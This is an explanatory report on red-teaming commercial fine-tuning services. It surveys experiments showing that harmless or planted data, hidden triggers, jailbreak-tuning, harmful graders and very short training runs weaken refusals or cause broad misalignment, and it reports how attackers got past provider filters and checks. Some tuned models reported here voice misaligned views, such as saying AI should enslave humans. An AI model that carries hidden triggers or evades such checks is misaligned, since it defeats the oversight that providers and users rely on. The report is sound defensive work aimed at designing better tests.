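Anthropic has let customers fine-tune Claude only through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. It announced the feature in July 2024, in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), and made it generally available that November. Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model at the time, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). In July 2026 AWS still listed it among the models customers could fine-tune. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the choice of model works as a safeguard, because an attacker who defeats every check gets a small model from 2024.

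In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared what eight AI companies released or let customers fine-tune. Google offered supervised fine-tuning of five Gemini models through its cloud platform, Vertex AI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Institute treated as Google's flagship. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba also kept the weights of their flagships private, but the Institute listed no fine-tuning service for those models. An interface test would have mattered more for Google's service than for any other in the comparison.

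The Institute notes that safety mitigations are in place for both Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini but doesn't describe them. They could include data screening, a test of each tuned model or filters on its answers, and each of these would miss things the others catch.

Other services fine-tune open-weight models. AWS added 12 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to its SageMaker AI service in March 2026 (AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026)). *Cortex Training*, from the data company Snowflake, presents its service as a way to run custom training without managing the hardware. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) lists the steps for customers of the cloud company Crusoe, who pick a model, upload data, choose settings and submit the job. The listed steps don't include a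 harm check. Crusoe then returns the weights, and the customer can run the model anywhere.

Once the customer has downloaded the weights, Crusoe can't monitor use or withdraw the model. A job check would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could train the same open-weight model elsewhere, but it would warn a careless customer whose model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Everyday harms and severe harms

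OpenAI's job check mostly screens for harms other than those that worry the company most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without special safeguards. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

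OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control over a model. The two checks on fine-tuning jobs only loosely match these risks.

| Severe harm in OpenAI's frameworks | Closest category in OpenAI's job check | Closest category in Microsoft's job check |
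|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Illicit acts | Violence, perhaps |
| Large cyberattacks | Illicit acts | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Propaganda | None |
| AI self-improvement and loss of control | None | None |

Questions about making biological weapons and questions about shoplifting would presumably both count as questions about illicit acts, and the pass mark applies to the whole category. Suppose a test has 200 questions on illicit acts, ten of them about biological weapons, and a model may answer at most 5%. A model that answered all ten and refused the other 190 would score exactly 5% and could pass. OpenAI may weight the dangerous questions more heavily or test them separately. If it does neither, a separate pass mark for weapons questions would be an easy improvement.

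The mismatch is partly reasonable, because job checks test safeguards while the framework is about capability. Most customers are also far more likely to cause everyday harm, such as building a chatbot that encourages self-harm, than a catastrophe. But because job checks don't measure capability, they can't support a claim that fine-tuning leaves the risk of severe harm unchanged.

### When opening fine-tuning calls for new tests

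OpenAI's framework is closer to a commitment to test the interface than its customer guides are. OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" for an existing model, along with releasing the weights, among the changes that can require a new assessment. The AI Security Institute gives similar advice, but OpenAI has written it into its own policy.

The commitment covers a change only if the change could plausibly take the model over a danger threshold and OpenAI's existing reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides unclear cases. Under these rules, OpenAI could open fine-tuning for a weak model, conclude that its existing reports still apply and run no new tests.

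If the change does count, OpenAI runs automated capability tests and sends the results to the committee, which can ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, which already covers part of the risk from fine-tuning. If that version can't help with a biological weapon, a customer won't get such help just by removing the model's refusals. The customer might still teach the model something new, which a test of the original model wouldn't reveal. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as part of capability testing when it plans to release a model's weights. It doesn't give fine-tuning interfaces as another example, although their customers can also train the model on specialist data.

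For a model above what OpenAI calls the High threshold, the company must also show that its safeguards are good enough. It can argue that the model resists misuse, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Fine-tuning weakens the first argument most, so a strong model with a fine-tuning interface depends mainly on monitoring and restricting access. An interface test most needs to examine those two safeguards.

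OpenAI suggests that red-teamers measure safeguards by recording how much effort each success took, how many harmful requests the monitors caught, how many of the monitors' alarms were false, and how many accounts they could create without detection. Counting undetected accounts would fill a gap in the GPT-4 exercises, where OpenAI knew who the testers were. All four measures could apply to a fine-tuning interface with little change.

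OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. It also promises to have outsiders test its safeguards when it judges that a deployment warrants it. A new fine-tuning service might or might not count as a major deployment.

None of the OpenAI and Microsoft documents described here reports an interface test with the number of trial jobs and the share that got through. For customer guides, this omission is only weak evidence that no tests were run, since a company would be more likely to put the results in a system card. OpenAI's list of system cards from November 2024 had none for a fine-tuning service. The Future of Life Institute's comparison doesn't show whether Google or Anthropic tested their interfaces, because it covers safeguards and not tests of them.

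### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026. Since July 2, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an organisation can create fine-tuning jobs only if it has used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The closure will be complete on January 6, 2027, when nobody will be able to create new jobs.

The notice gives no reason. This is a little unusual, since OpenAI attributes other retirements on the same page to declining use or a wish to make choosing a model easier. On OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who quoted the closure email guessed that the company wanted to save money. Safety could have played a part, but nothing OpenAI has published about the closure supports that, so it would be a mistake to count the closure as a result of red-teaming.

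Whatever the reason, the closure reduces the risk from new attackers, who can no longer sign up and would need an account that was already active. It doesn't reduce the risk from careless customers who are still training models. Existing tuned models stay in use, so OpenAI still has to monitor them after it stops checking new ones.

Reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI was due to end more than ten weeks before the final deadline, because the company's guide lists only o4-mini for it and that model was scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down the same day, which would leave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for supervised fine-tuning.

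OpenAI also planned to shut its Evals platform on November 30. Its fine-tuning guides point customers to this platform to compare a tuned model with the original. Customers who train a model in the last five weeks before the deadline will need another way to do the testing OpenAI tells them to do. OpenAI has published instructions for moving to another tool, Promptfoo.

### What customers could still fine-tune in 2026

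The strongest OpenAI model open to fine-tuning in 2026 was GPT-5, on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft announced in its May Foundry update that reinforcement fine-tuning of the model was generally available to approved customers, who must ask their Microsoft account team for an invitation (Microsoft (2026)). This resembles the proposal by Halawi and colleagues to let only trusted partners fine-tune strong models, though Microsoft doesn't explain how it chooses customers or whether it limits access for safety reasons.

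OpenAI had used a less strict version of the same idea when it launched reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini. It limited access to verified organisations, as VentureBeat reported, and offered half-price training to those that shared their data with the company. Verification makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name. An invitation should be harder still to get, but the protection it gives depends on how well the company vets the people it invites.

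Microsoft also pauses any reinforcement fine-tuning job once it has cost $5,000. The customer can then resume the job, with no further limit. The pause protects customers from surprise bills but would hardly hinder a well-funded attacker.

The dates for older models vary by provider. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila promised existing customers that they could keep training both models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until March 2027. GPT-4.1 can be trained on Microsoft's platform until the base model retires, which Microsoft had scheduled for October 14.

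| Service | Models | Terms | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | August 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, reinforcement only | By invitation | June 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller Gemini models | Supervised fine-tuning | Late 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku and Amazon Nova models, among others | Customers supply their own data | July 2026 |
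| Amazon SageMaker AI | Open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b | Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning | March 2026 |

None of the closed models in the table was its developer's newest by the second half of 2026. OpenAI planned to remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its own API on December 11, 2026, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A test of these services in 2026 would therefore have measured the risk from models at least a generation behind. This is reassuring for now, but it also means that companies may have little recent practice in testing an interface to their best model if they decide to open one again.

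### Legal duties

New rules for frontier AI could require companies to test fine-tuning access, but OpenAI's account of its duties doesn't mention such testing. The introduction to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* names two sets of rules as examples, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It doesn't mention New York's RAISE Act.

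For California, the document serves as OpenAI's published framework for managing catastrophic risks. For the EU, it is a public summary of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, the Code's term for the most serious ones. In both cases, OpenAI says it evaluates the model before deployment, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes down why. The sections on assessing and reducing risk don't mention fine-tuning.

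Company documents leave room for testing fine-tuning interfaces before release. OpenAI says it considers a model's release and distribution strategy when it chooses safeguards. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might stop holding. Letting customers fine-tune the model would be an obvious condition to include. If OpenAI includes it, opening a fine-tuning interface would lead the company to revisit its original safety argument, much as the *Preparedness Framework* intends.

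OpenAI's account is the company's own reading of its duties, and it leaves the main legal questions open. One is whether opening a fine-tuning interface counts as a new deployment under each set of rules, a change to an existing one, or neither. Another is whether a duty to assess safeguards covers data screening and checks on fine-tuning jobs, which protect the service rather than the original model. The rules would also have to establish who is responsible when a tuned model causes harm, since the developer, cloud provider and customer can be three different companies. With Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, for example, Anthropic made the model, Amazon runs the training, and the customer chooses the data.

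## Experiments showing which failures a test should look for

Few interface tests have been published, so controlled experiments are the best guide to what a test should cover. In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on data they knew well and measured how the models changed. Some of the largest changes came from data that no reasonable filter would block.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

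In an early experiment, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public interface, and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers that resemble what a careless customer might upload. For comparison, they also trained both models on ten openly harmful examples. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The rates below count only answers with the worst score.

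| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, which the researchers kept for the test.

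Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but a homework chatbot that answered a third of harmful requests would still be unsuitable for a school. In both models, refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so an average over all categories can hide a serious failure in one.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama 2's safety, which is a reason to test the most extreme settings an interface allows. Qi and colleagues also tried to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing examples of good refusals into the Alpaca training data. The rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to about 20%, and 1,000 refusals worked no better than 500.

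Pelrine and colleagues ran a similar experiment on GPT-4, testing it with 520 harmful requests. OpenAI's filter rejected both of their openly harmful training sets, one of 10 examples and one of 100, but accepted their harmless sets. Training on one harmless set of 100 examples raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training on another, with 1,000 examples from Alpaca, raised it only to 1.3%. That is about seven harmful answers instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

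The researchers measured these rates with a prompting aid, an addition to each request that makes a weakened model more likely to comply. The aid had almost no effect on the original GPT-4. Without it, the rates were 0% for the original, 37.3% after training on the damaging set and 0% after training on Alpaca. The aid made a much bigger difference for another model trained only on harmless data, which answered 3.5% of plain requests harmfully, but 80.8% with the aid. A job check that used only plain requests might well have passed this model.

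If OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with Alpaca alone, it would have concluded that benign fine-tuning was safe. But the same 1,000 examples weakened GPT-3.5, whose rate without the prompting aid rose from 12.7% to 21.5%. A good result with one harmless dataset is therefore weak evidence that other datasets are safe, or even that the same dataset is safe for another model.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose an idea that may explain the contrast. They suggest that harmless examples do the most damage when they train a model to answer questions it previously refused and the model can't fit them by learning a narrow exception. In one comparison, a small Llama model initially refused 91% of the prompts in one harmless set and 94% in another. The attack success rate was 69% after training on the first set and 5% after training on the second, which the model could fit by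 learning a narrow exception. Across nine such sets, the refusal rate before training barely predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.10).

These experiments used artificial datasets with one training run each, so they don't show how often a real customer's data would do this. But they suggest that testers should include harmless jobs on subjects where the original model tends to be overcautious, such as medicine, computer security or the pest-control firm's rat poison. Testers also have to run the jobs, because counting refusals in advance won't identify the dangerous ones.

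Accidental damage also occurs in models newer than those of 2023. In September 2026 experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on even the mildest set of harmless examples raised the attack success rate above 52%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A customer can also make a model worse in ways that have nothing to do with refusals. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. A software firm might accidentally cause this by training a model on old code full of security holes.

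In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice to people who hadn't asked for it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

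Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore suspected that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. If they are right, a filter that checks each answer for harmful content will often miss the problem.

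A check of the finished model can also miss emergent misalignment if it only counts refusals, because many models with the problem still refuse most openly harmful requests. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, misalignment rose in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed normal when asked plain questions. Testers should therefore ask ordinary open questions as well as harmful ones, and ask some of them in the format of the customer's own data.

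If a model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, testers need to sample about 300 answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer.

Other researchers have found the effect with different data and models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. In June 2026, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* described GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that customers could tune through OpenAI's public interface, so it remained a practical concern.

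Emergent misalignment does not always occur, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models. Only two, both among the largest, showed it consistently across repeated runs. The share of bad data needed to cause it also varies by subject. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), GPT-4o became misaligned when about 75% of its coding examples were bad, but about 25% was enough for health advice. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on a carelessly edited archive may therefore be at more risk than a software firm.

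Because some models drift after any fine-tuning, a test also needs control runs on harmless data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after training. It counts a change as misalignment only if the change is statistically significant and larger than the one harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. This is a good rule for an interface test too, because without it testers might blame a customer's data for a change that any fine-tuning job would have caused.

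### Planted data and hidden triggers

A third party who plants data may want to change only what a model says about one subject. Pelrine and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 2,269 harmless examples and 15 hostile to a well-known politician, which made up about 0.7% of the data. When asked 20 questions about the politician, the fine-tuned model gave six negative answers and the original model gave one, a difference that could be due to chance. With 30 planted examples, all 20 answers were negative.

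OpenAI's data filter accepted these sets. The model with 30 planted examples also scored 83.0% on the general knowledge exam MMLU, slightly above the original's 82.2%, so a routine quality test would not have revealed the problem. A test of the finished model can find this kind of slant only if someone asks about the slanted subject.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the subject. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4 on conspiracy theories and then asked about theories that weren't in the training data. The share of truthful answers to an open question fell from 100% to 6.6%. With different wording, the share was 60%. A tester who used only the second wording would have badly underestimated the problem.

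A hidden trigger makes the damage harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in the input, and then behaves as the attacker intended. Qi and colleagues built such a model from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% with it. A check on the fine-tuning job that allowed up to 5% harmful answers would have passed this model unless the testers happened to use the trigger.

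Testers would be unlikely to guess the trigger. Li and colleagues list words, long templates, subjects and languages as possible triggers. Earlier researchers had reported that one kind of trigger carried over between languages almost perfectly in larger models, but it failed completely in the models of one to four billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. Testers therefore can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

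Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can also appear only when a trigger is present. More worryingly, a fix can cause this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that companies use to reduce misalignment. All three made some of the misalignment appear only in response to triggers, including quite innocent prompts, although they also lowered the rate when a trigger was present. A provider that adds such a fix after a failed test should search for triggers again, not just repeat the questions that revealed the problem.

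In an interface test, unlike a check on a real fine-tuning job, the testers know the trigger because they planted it. They can measure the model with and without it to find out how much harm the provider's ordinary check would have let through.

### Traits passed on through innocuous data

Many customers train a model on text that another model wrote, because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that such text can pass on unwanted traits even when its content is unrelated to them, an effect they call subliminal learning.

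The main test of misalignment used only numbers generated by a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. The newly trained model gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, about 10% of the time. That was about ten times the rate for models trained on numbers from well-behaved versions.

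A second experiment is more realistic, since few customers would train a model on strings of numbers. The training data were worked solutions to school mathematics problems, strictly filtered to remove wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. The model still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

Cloud and colleagues also prove that a small training step of this kind moves the student (the model that learns) towards the teacher (the model that produced the data). In a simplified version of the argument, both start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. This changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the outputs. If the student is trained to copy those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is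 proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the data are about.

The argument assumes that both models started from the same weights, and most of the results also depended on this. Traits didn't pass between most pairs of different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share starting weights. This limits the threat, but the condition isn't rare. A customer meets it by using one tuned version of GPT-4.1 to write training data for the next.

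Data screening is nearly useless against this failure because the examples contain nothing objectionable, but a provider can still test the finished model and ask where the data came from. The simplest way to test an interface is to generate clean-looking data with a model known to be misaligned, train a model with the same base on that data, and see whether the check on the fine-tuning job detects any difference.

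### Deliberate misuse

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and OpenAI's filter didn't stop them, which shows that the filter was weak at the time. Another ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful, also got through, and the rate of harmful answers then rose from 0% to 87.3%. This second result is more troubling because a stricter filter for harmful text wouldn't necessarily have helped. Halawi and colleagues later confirmed this for GPT-4 with a covert attack.

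Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning interface is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than people assume. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, when the interface accepted even openly harmful data. It is less obviously true of a service with several working safeguards, so an interface test should measure how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

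By 2025 both the filters and the attacks had improved. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, two of them only partially. They used 60 harmful requests and scored the responses from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Their strongest type of attack scored close to 1 on many of the models. The newer models seemed, if anything, more vulnerable.

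The choice of attack made a large difference. A simpler attack gave GPT-4o a score of about 0.35, while versions with a trigger or a similar cue reached 0.7 or more. A company that tried only the simpler attack would have underestimated the risk by half. Of the four OpenAI models tested for general ability, all but GPT-4.1 mini did about as well on MMLU after the strongest attacks as before, so an attacker would usually keep a capable model.

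These results come from companies with different safeguards. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosts Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, but the attacks got past their filters. Google's Vertex AI had no such screening at the time, so the Gemini results show what happens without a filter. Gemini 1.5 Flash was around 50 percentage points less harmful when most of its training data was harmless. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points. A filter that limits the share of harmful data may therefore protect one model reasonably well but do little for its successor.

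Like Bowen and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues call for red-teaming before release. They go further by saying that companies should also show that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

### Training for a single request

Test-time training, a newer technique, might make job checks harder in another way. The service briefly trains a model on material related to one request, answers the request and then discards the changes. This can improve performance on difficult problems, but the customer is waiting for the answer, so a check that takes an hour would be useless.

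Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, to test attacks based on test-time training. No dedicated service for test-time training existed, so they ran ordinary fine-tuning jobs with very few steps. They tested GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 50 harmful requests, and an attack cost less than $2. After ten training steps, 68% of individual answers were harmful with one attack and 81% with another. When the researchers generated ten answers to each request, 98% of requests got at least one harmful answer with the first attack and 100% with the second.

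The attacks failed with fewer than five training steps. On Tinker, training on the request alone, without a harmful target, also had no effect, though it weakened some smaller models on the researchers' own machines. With Qwen3 8B, a smaller model on the same service, one attack succeeded on 56% of requests after five steps but 2% after ten. Longer training doesn't always make an attack more successful, so testers should try several lengths.

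Since both models' weights are public, the experiment matters mainly as a warning to companies that plan to offer test-time training on a closed model. It also shows why a test should sample more than one answer per request. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time looks fairly safe in a single try, but an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of success if the tries are independent.

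### Information that leaks out

The messages that help honest customers fix a failed job can also help attackers. When Amazon's filter flagged part of the data that Murphy and colleagues wanted to use, they replaced that part and the data passed.

They didn't measure how much this feedback helped them. An interface test could measure this by giving one team the normal messages and another team only a delayed yes or no, then comparing how many jobs each needs to get a harmful model through.

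A fine-tuned model can also leak information. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to give out email addresses, then asked it for those of 20 AI researchers who weren't in the fine-tuning data. It gave ten correct addresses. Eight of them would have been easy to guess from the person's name, so only two are good evidence that the model was revealing memorised information. The test was small, but the attack got past a safeguard intended to catch such data, as OpenAI's filter had already blocked two similar datasets from other researchers.

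### Graders that reward bad answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments on an internal version of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning interface. The researchers fine-tuned the reasoning model o3-mini and a version of it made without any safety data. Harmful graders rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and others rewarded good answers.

Models trained with the good graders never became misaligned. With the bad graders, the models in all but one run eventually earned high scores, meaning they had learned to give bad answers. The exception was a run meant to teach the ordinary o3-mini to give incorrect health advice. Training collapsed, and the model showed no misalignment. A tester who tried only that grader might have decided that the interface was safe.

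*Token Buncher* (2025) considers customers who deliberately use reinforcement fine-tuning to remove refusals. In open-weight models of three to eight billion parameters, fewer than 100 training steps got past most of the built-in safeguards. The paper argues that this is a greater risk than harmful supervised fine-tuning with the same computing power, partly because the model may keep more of the reasoning ability that an attacker needs for complex tasks.

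The experiments used small models on the researchers' own hardware, so no provider inspected the grader or the result. They are therefore better evidence of what the training method can do than of whether an attack would succeed on a commercial service. Microsoft's invitation-only service for GPT-5 would have been a natural place to test harmful graders on a much stronger model.

### What laboratory success rates leave out

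An attack success rate of 90% means that a judge, usually another AI model, marked 90% of the answers to a particular list of requests as harmful, not that 90% of attackers will cause harm. When Antonelli and colleagues gave a standard judge 50 useless outputs from overtrained models, such as gibberish or the request repeated back, it marked all 50 as harmful. Without a correction for this, their attack success rates would have been up to 13 percentage points too high.

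How researchers prompt the model also changes the rate. In tests by Pelrine and colleagues, the prompting aid raised the rate for the original GPT-3.5 from 12.7% to 63.7% without fine-tuning. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore risky unless the papers used the same requests, prompting aid and judge.

Even an accurate rate of harmful answers measures only one step toward harm. Suppose a firm's chatbot gets 50,000 messages a year and one in 10,000 is a harmful request. If careless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 30%, the firm can expect 1.5 harmful answers a year instead of one every 20 years. Across 1,000 such firms, that is 1,500 a year. The damage they do depends on who asked, whether the answer was correct, and whether a quick web search would have found the same information.

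Researchers studying deliberate misuse rarely have to complete all the steps a real attacker would, such as keeping an account open and getting an answer good enough to act on. But attackers can keep trying for months, while a research team stops when it has enough results for a paper. Laboratory rates are most useful for comparing safeguards under the same conditions and for finding failures that a provider didn't know about.

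### A minimum set of trials

The experiments suggest that an interface test should cover at least the following. Some failures can have more than one cause, so the second column lists who is most likely to be responsible.

| Failure class | Actor | Safeguard tested | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data weakens refusals | Careless customer | Training, check of the finished model | Many kinds of harmless data, including subjects where the original model is overcautious; requests with and without a prompting aid |
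| Narrow data causes broad misalignment | Careless customer, third party | Check of the finished model | Flawed code and flawed advice; open questions in several formats; harmless control runs |
| Planted data slants one subject | Third party | Data screening, check of the finished model | Small amounts of slanted data; differently worded questions on the subject |
| Hidden trigger | Malicious customer, third party | Check of the finished model, monitoring in use | Several types of trigger known to the testers; requests with and without them |
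| Innocuous data passes on a trait | Careless customer | Check of the finished model, questions about where data came from | Clean-looking data from a misaligned model with the same base |
| Openly harmful data | Malicious customer | Data screening | New harmful files that the filter's engineers haven't seen |
| Covert attack or jailbreak-tuning | Malicious customer | All safeguards together | Experienced outside attackers with repeated attempts; scores for the quality of answers |
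| Very short training for one request | Malicious customer | Speed of the job check, monitoring in use | Several training lengths; at least ten answers per request |
| Leaked feedback or private data | Malicious customer | Messages to customers, check of the finished model | Attacks with and without detailed messages; requests for private details |
| Harmful grader | Malicious or careless customer | Screening of graders, check of the finished model | Several bad graders with harmless prompts; good graders as controls |

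Testers should repeat these trials for every base model on offer, since the same data can leave one model unharmed and badly weaken another. Fine-tuning jobs on the closed models that Murphy and colleagues tested cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Using three datasets or graders for each of the ten rows, with three runs of each, would require 90 jobs. At those rates, the jobs would cost about $4,500 per base model and take 135 to 360 hours if run one at a time. Skilled people to design the jobs and read the answers would probably cost much more.

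## Experiments on what tests catch and miss

A test of a fine-tuned model can cover only a tiny part of what people might ask it. If the model fails on a fraction p of the relevant requests and a tester sends n of them, chosen at random, the chance that all n tests miss the failure is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the pest-control firm's model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests. A tester who sends 330 such requests, the number Qi and colleagues used, has a 19% chance (0.995^330) of seeing no failures. Getting that down to 5% takes about 600 requests. As a rule of thumb, if the failure rate is p, a tester needs 3/p requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Conversely, a tester who sees no failures in 330 requests can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3/330, or 0.9%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

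Often only a few of the requests can reveal a given problem. If fine-tuning has damaged only the answers about malware, and the model now fails on 5% of malware requests, the 300 requests on other subjects can't reveal the problem. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 malware requests will reveal it either.

More tests don't help if the failure occurs only under a condition that the tests never create. Suppose someone has planted a trigger, and the firm's model refuses every harmful request unless the trigger is present. For requests without the trigger, p is zero, so the tester will miss the failure whether they send 330 requests or 330 million. Guessing the trigger hardly helps. If it could be any ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possibilities, and a million different guesses have a 0.04% chance of including the right one.

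A provider can find a rare failure by running more tests, but to find a hidden one it needs some idea of where to look, which the customer's data may provide.

### An AI auditor with the data and both models

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues published a test of how much this information helps. They set up Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as an auditor to investigate fine-tuning jobs and give each one a risk score from 0 to 10.

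The auditor could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset from a second model, question the original and fine-tuned models, and run code. It could also run Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to what it had found in the data. For example, if it suspected a trigger, it could repeat the benchmark with the trigger present.

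The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface to make 13 models. Eight were adversarial, and OpenAI's existing checks hadn't stopped them. The other five were benign, fine-tuned on general instructions, protein data, Kashmiri (a language with little training data), and insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 adversarial audits and 100 benign ones per set. The table shows how often the auditor caught the adversarial models at three false positive rates.

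| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summary of all data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
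| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the best set of tools caught 56.2%. The standard benchmark alone caught 19.4% and reading the data alone caught 23.1%. Questioning the two models was almost useless without the data, because the auditor didn't know what to ask.

The standard benchmark did poorly because many of the adversarial models gave harmful answers only under the conditions the attacker had trained them for. Once the researchers recreated those conditions, the same benchmark showed that the models were severely unsafe.

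### How one false alarm changes the result

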